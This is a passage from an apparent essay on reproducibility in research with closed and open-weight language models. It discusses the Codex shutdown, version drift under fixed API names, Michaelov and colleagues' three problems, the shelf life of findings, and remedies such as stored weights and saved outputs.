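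Differences this large also occur between current models. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference. The share of 183 randomly chosen papers rated worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, than with Opus 4.6, released that February. In a sample of 22 papers, 15 went from accept to reject and none went the other way, whereas rerunning either version changed the verdict on only one paper. Telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions did not close the gap, which was 79 points with that prompt.

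But the two versions mostly agreed on which papers were better. On another 57 papers, the correlation between their rankings was 0.73 (1 would be perfect agreement), even though their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. A study of how many papers Opus 4.6 accepts would fail badly if rerun on Opus 5.5, while a study of which papers it prefers would have a decent chance of replicating. Some updates also have a smaller effect. In five of Guo's eleven comparisons between consecutive generations of models, the acceptance rate changed by 12 points or less.

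Comparisons like these can show that a change of model is big enough to explain a failed rerun, but not that it caused the failure, because the size of the effect depends so much on the task. The hate speech results, for example, provide very little evidence about how well Pan's snapshot translated Python.

### Changes under a fixed name

The argument for snapshots assumes that they don't change while they are available. Angermeir and colleagues would have liked to test OpenAI's promise that they don't, but too few of the papers they studied named a snapshot. Aliases are less reliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same undated API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

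There is now some evidence of changes under fixed names too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports on a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic says it does not update. Anthropic says the systems around the model, such as safety filters and the software that routes requests, can cause "minor differences". Between June and August 2026, the model's use of its optional reasoning step at the low setting fell from 59% of runs to none, and the model began refusing two questions about veterinary cases. If the weights were the same, preserving a model's weights is not always enough to make results reproducible.

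A second case is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The measured effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight in June. The paper calls an unannounced update by OpenAI the only plausible explanation. That seems too confident, since a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce eight exact zeros. GPT-4o is due to be shut down in January, which leaves little time to test either explanation.

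## When research can rely on closed models

Soon after the Codex shutdown, other researchers began to ask whether science should use closed models at all. Arthur Spirling, a political scientist, wanted science to move away from them. In *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science* (2023), he pointed out that a company may no longer support the technology when another group tries to replicate a study. In a passage reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Open Source Large Language Models*, he admitted that proprietary models are convenient. But he expected open ones to win out, as open software had in statistics, where most of his colleagues now use R or Python. The comparison is limited, since R runs on any laptop and a large language model doesn't. Spirling also wanted governments to fund large joint projects, like CERN in particle physics, to build open models for research.

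Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) propose a milder rule in the title of their comment, *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*. For psychology, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) recommend prioritising open models and standardising how researchers report the models they use, in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*.

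Anna Rogers, a computational linguist, objected to using closed models as baselines, the standard systems against which a paper compares its own. Willison, in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, quotes her rule that a model cannot be a "requisite baseline" unless it is open and reasonably reproducible. This seems right, because a reviewer who demands a comparison with GPT-4 makes the paper include a number that may be impossible to check two years later. ACL Rolling Review, a peer review service in computational linguistics, tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. Michaelov and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no other policy on studying closed models at any research venue.

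Kapoor and Narayanan exposed a serious flaw in a widely reported result by testing GPT-4, a closed model, on composite numbers. Rogers's further claim that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" therefore goes too far.

Researchers may choose a closed model because it is the best one for the task. Running a large open-weight model also takes expensive hardware and some skill, whereas anyone with an account can use a closed model, often for very little money. Researchers who want to know how AI affects its users have to study products such as ChatGPT, because hundreds of millions of people use them.

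Michaelov and colleagues accept the point about products but not the ones about performance and cost. They argue that nobody should choose a closed model for its reported performance alone, because comparisons with closed models are unreliable. They also find it unclear what anyone learns from a study that supports no reliable conclusion, however cheap it was. Their answer on performance seems too strict. If a closed model solved half the problems in a test and every open one solved a twentieth, someone who studied only open models would badly underestimate what AI can do.

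### Three problems and six kinds of claim

Michaelov and colleagues sort research by what it tries to establish, and then work out which of three problems affects each kind.

The *versioning problem* is a broader form of the Codex problem. A researcher who tests a model usually wants to know how it will behave next time, which requires the model to stay the same. The owner of a closed model can change it, retire it or run it on different hardware without telling anyone. Some products also adapt to a user's earlier chats, so two people may get different behaviour on the same day.

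The *credit assignment problem* arises because a closed product often contains more than a language model. The company may add a hidden system prompt (instructions that come before the user's own), filters, web search or a calculator. If the product does well at arithmetic, an outsider can't tell whether the answers came from the model or the calculator. This problem would remain even if the company never changed or retired anything.

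The *information restriction problem* is that closed models return text and little else, while many tests need the probabilities a model assigns to words. For example, to find out whether a model follows a rule of grammar, researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to a correct sentence and to the same sentence with one small error. Asking the model which sentence is correct is a different test, because it also measures how well the model answers questions about language. Some APIs return probabilities for the model's own output, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since the early systems GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that gives probabilities for words the researcher picks.

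Their conclusions fit in a table:

| Goal of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle, if someone fixes versioning | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, if someone fixes versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
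| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if someone fixes all three problems | Yes |
| Studying internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

An existence proof shows that at least one system can do a task. One success is enough, so it doesn't matter whether the model later changes or which part of the product produced the result.

Whether research can rely on closed models in practice or "only in principle" depends mostly on the company. To fix versioning, the company would have to let users choose an exact version, keep that version available for a reasonable period and give credible assurances that it was doing so. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does all this, though dated snapshots and published retirement dates partly meet these conditions. To fix credit assignment, the company could offer the language model without the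 extra parts, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3.

The table slightly simplifies the argument in the text. Michaelov and colleagues allow researchers to compare two closed products as complete products once versioning is no longer a problem, as long as the researchers don't claim to know why one does better. The table omits the text's point that missing probabilities limit ordinary evaluations.

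### Two imaginary Codex studies

Suppose that in 2022 a team used Codex to generate 5,000 programs for scheduling a hospital's night shifts under a long list of rules, and one program produced a better schedule than any known before. If the team publishes the schedule, anyone can check it against the rules by hand, even after Codex is no longer available.

Suppose a second team gave Codex 500 beginners' exercises. Codex solved 62% in Python and 51% in Java, and the team concluded that Codex was better at Python. This is a claim about how Codex behaves, so checking it fully requires running Codex again. If the team saved the answers, a reader can rescore them, but without access to Codex can't test whether clearer Java prompts would have closed the gap.

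The same paper can contain both kinds of claim. If the first team also wrote that Codex finds such a schedule about once in 5,000 attempts, that claim would be an evaluation, as hard to check as the second team's scores. If the second team added that Codex was better at Python because OpenAI had trained it on more Python, the team would have struggled to show this even while Codex was available, because outsiders couldn't see the training data.

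Kapoor and Narayanan's argument applies fully to the second study and hardly at all to the first. Madaan and colleagues' experiments on everyday goals were like the second study because they reported scores.

### Do results about a retired model still matter?

Perhaps little is lost when a model disappears, because people have moved on to better ones. The computer scientist Mark Finlayson says in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

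Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated each experiment on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted trend lines to estimate how much of each original effect remained by the end of that period, and called a finding expired if a fifth or less remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight (16%) had persisted and three (6%) had grown stronger.

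Most of the findings that no longer hold concern tasks that models used to get wrong, such as counting letters or finding a fact in the middle of a long text. In 2023, for example, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references ChatGPT gave were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to two recent models, which rarely invented references. Findings about preferences and judgement lasted better. Models that grade text still favour their own writing, and the effect is now stronger than in the original paper.

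None of this shows that the expired findings were wrong, so the 44% is not an error rate. The 55% may be exactly right for the ChatGPT of 2023. A failed rerun on a 2026 model is very weak evidence against a Codex paper because μ_old − μ_new, in the equation from the first section, is large.

But the same numbers are a problem for anyone who uses old papers as a guide to current models. Even a flawless, reproducible Codex study could be weak evidence about what models do now. Slow publishing makes this worse. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes an April 2026 paper which reported that doctoral students outperform "generative AI" on some kinds of exam question. The paper had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. That paper is not unusual. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, includes a journal article on AI learning assistants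 whose model family, GPT-4o, was about 634 days old at publication.

So is there any point in checking the old results? Yes, partly because studies of change depend on them. Queen and Zou's measure is a ratio:

e = effect in newer models / effect reported in the original paper

Suppose an old model had a bias of 20 points, but a bug led the original paper to report 60, and newer models show a bias of 12. Then e is 12/60, or 0.2, and the finding counts as expired. With the correct figure, e would be 12/20, or 0.6, so more than half of the bias remains. A low e can therefore come from an error in the old paper as well as from progress in the new models. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks, but nobody can run new ones on a model that is no longer available.

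Their 50 findings are also not a random sample. Embarrassing failures probably attract both citations and attention from companies that can fix them, so the share of expired findings may well be lower among ordinary papers.

### What open weights fix

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed open models as the remedy. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, makes the same case with Codex as the example and gives a more precise reason, which is that researchers can keep their own copies. Keeping a copy matters because a researcher who uses an open-weight model through someone else's service can lose access to it as quickly as to a closed one.

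This happened to Sarkar, who used only open models but ran them through a commercial host. He lost four models from his ranking, including gemma3:12b, a Google model that had come second. By mid-August 2026, ten of the fifteen models named anywhere in his study were gone. His follow-up experiment, on a different kind of prompt, had only four models in common with the original, too few to tell whether the ranking had changed.

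Sarkar's experience shows that at least some hosting services for open-weight models don't resolve the versioning problem, contrary to what Michaelov and colleagues write. Sarkar writes that neither he nor a reviewer can query gemma3:12b any more, which is true of the host he used but a bit overstated, since anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can still run the model. They can't establish whether it is exactly the model that Sarkar tested, because he requested it by name and couldn't verify which weights produced the responses.

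Even researchers who run their own copy of a model may get different answers on different machines, because different hardware or software can round numbers differently. If two candidate words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may change too. Vilhuber (2026), in *Randomness in large language models*, therefore warns that reproducibility depends on the complete set of hardware and software, even with open weights. Setting the temperature to zero removes deliberate randomness but not these rounding differences. Vilhuber writes that exact reproduction is generally impossible with proprietary APIs.

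Vilhuber recommends treating a model's outputs as draws from a distribution, so a rerun has to match the original only within the range that chance would produce. This standard is more sensible than requiring identical words, which even open-weight models would often fail to produce. Stored weights make the test possible because they remove the largest source of uncertainty, a change of model. Researchers can record the remaining differences in hardware and software and, to some extent, test them.

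Open weights don't make old results apply to new models. *The Moving Target*, an audit of twelve generations of open chat models, found that their scores on trustworthiness tests changed substantially from one generation to the next. It recommends retesting before assuming that a score holds for a later version. Open weights also don't show whether a model saw the test questions during training, which can inflate its score. To check that, researchers need the training data, which a few projects such as Pythia and OLMo publish.

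### Partial remedies

Researchers who need a closed model can still reduce what is lost when the provider withdraws it. The easiest step is to report the exact snapshot and the date of each run, which would have saved Angermeir and colleagues from guessing which version of GPT-4 an earlier team had used. Some papers still omit these details. According to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, a December 2025 study of thirteen models as judges gave no query dates. Vilhuber proposes a reporting standard for articles and their accompanying data packages, with guidance for the editors who check those packages. However, reporting exactly which model was used doesn't give other researchers access to it.

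Researchers can sometimes also use saved outputs to answer questions that the original study didn't cover. Sarkar first measured only whether his models gave consistent answers. He later compared the saved outputs with the correct answers and found that roughly one in five items that the models presented as copied from a prompt matched no annotation in it. He estimates that half his paper would have been unfalsifiable if he had kept only summary tables. However, saved outputs can't show how a model would respond to a new prompt.

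Researchers can also run the same experiment on an open-weight model alongside the closed one, as Nguyen and colleagues did with StarCoder, so that others can later rerun part of the study. Suppose a faulty scoring program added ten points to both models' results. Years later, a second team could write its own scoring program, rerun the open model and find the fault. It would then have good reason to doubt the closed model's result too, even if nobody had saved that model's answers. If the open model's result holds up, the materials and code probably work, though the rerun doesn't check the closed model's own score. People can also keep testing part of any general claim that rests on both models.

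Researchers can check a score reported for a closed model only if they still have access to that model. Sallou, Durieux and Panichella (2023), in *Breaking the Silence*, addressed their guidelines on research with language models to the companies that provide them as well as to researchers, sensibly, because researchers can't arrange this access themselves. A guarantee of access would have to last for years and include people who had never used the model. It would also have to cover the surrounding system, since preserved weights behind a new safety filter may give different answers. Even then, outsiders would see only what the company chose to return, so most research on internal mechanisms would still be impossible.

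Independent hosting of open-weight models is more useful for that work. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, eDIF, give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models, which removes much of the hardware barrier. An independent host may also drop a model, but anyone who kept a copy of the weights can still load them if the licence allows it. A service could host a retired closed model this way only if the model's owner handed over the weights.

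### Kapoor and Narayanan's later work

In their October 2023 slides, Narayanan and Kapoor named three hard problems in evaluating language models: sensitivity to the prompt, construct validity (whether a test measures what it should) and contamination, where a model has seen the test material in training. All three also affect open-weight models. A researcher with a stored model can investigate them with new prompts and tests, but having the model doesn't make the original test a good one.

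Kapoor also worked on how to define and measure openness. He wrote the 2023 *Foundation Model Transparency Index* with seven others and was part of a larger group behind a 2024 framework for openness, which came out of a meeting, the Columbia Convening. Michaelov and colleagues cite both among proposals for defining how open or closed a model is. The 2023 post didn't need such a fine distinction, because it mostly contrasted Codex with models that anyone could download. More disclosure would help with credit assignment, because outsiders have less to guess when a company publishes its system prompts and describes its filters. It would help much less with versioning, since a company can document a model thoroughly and still shut it down.
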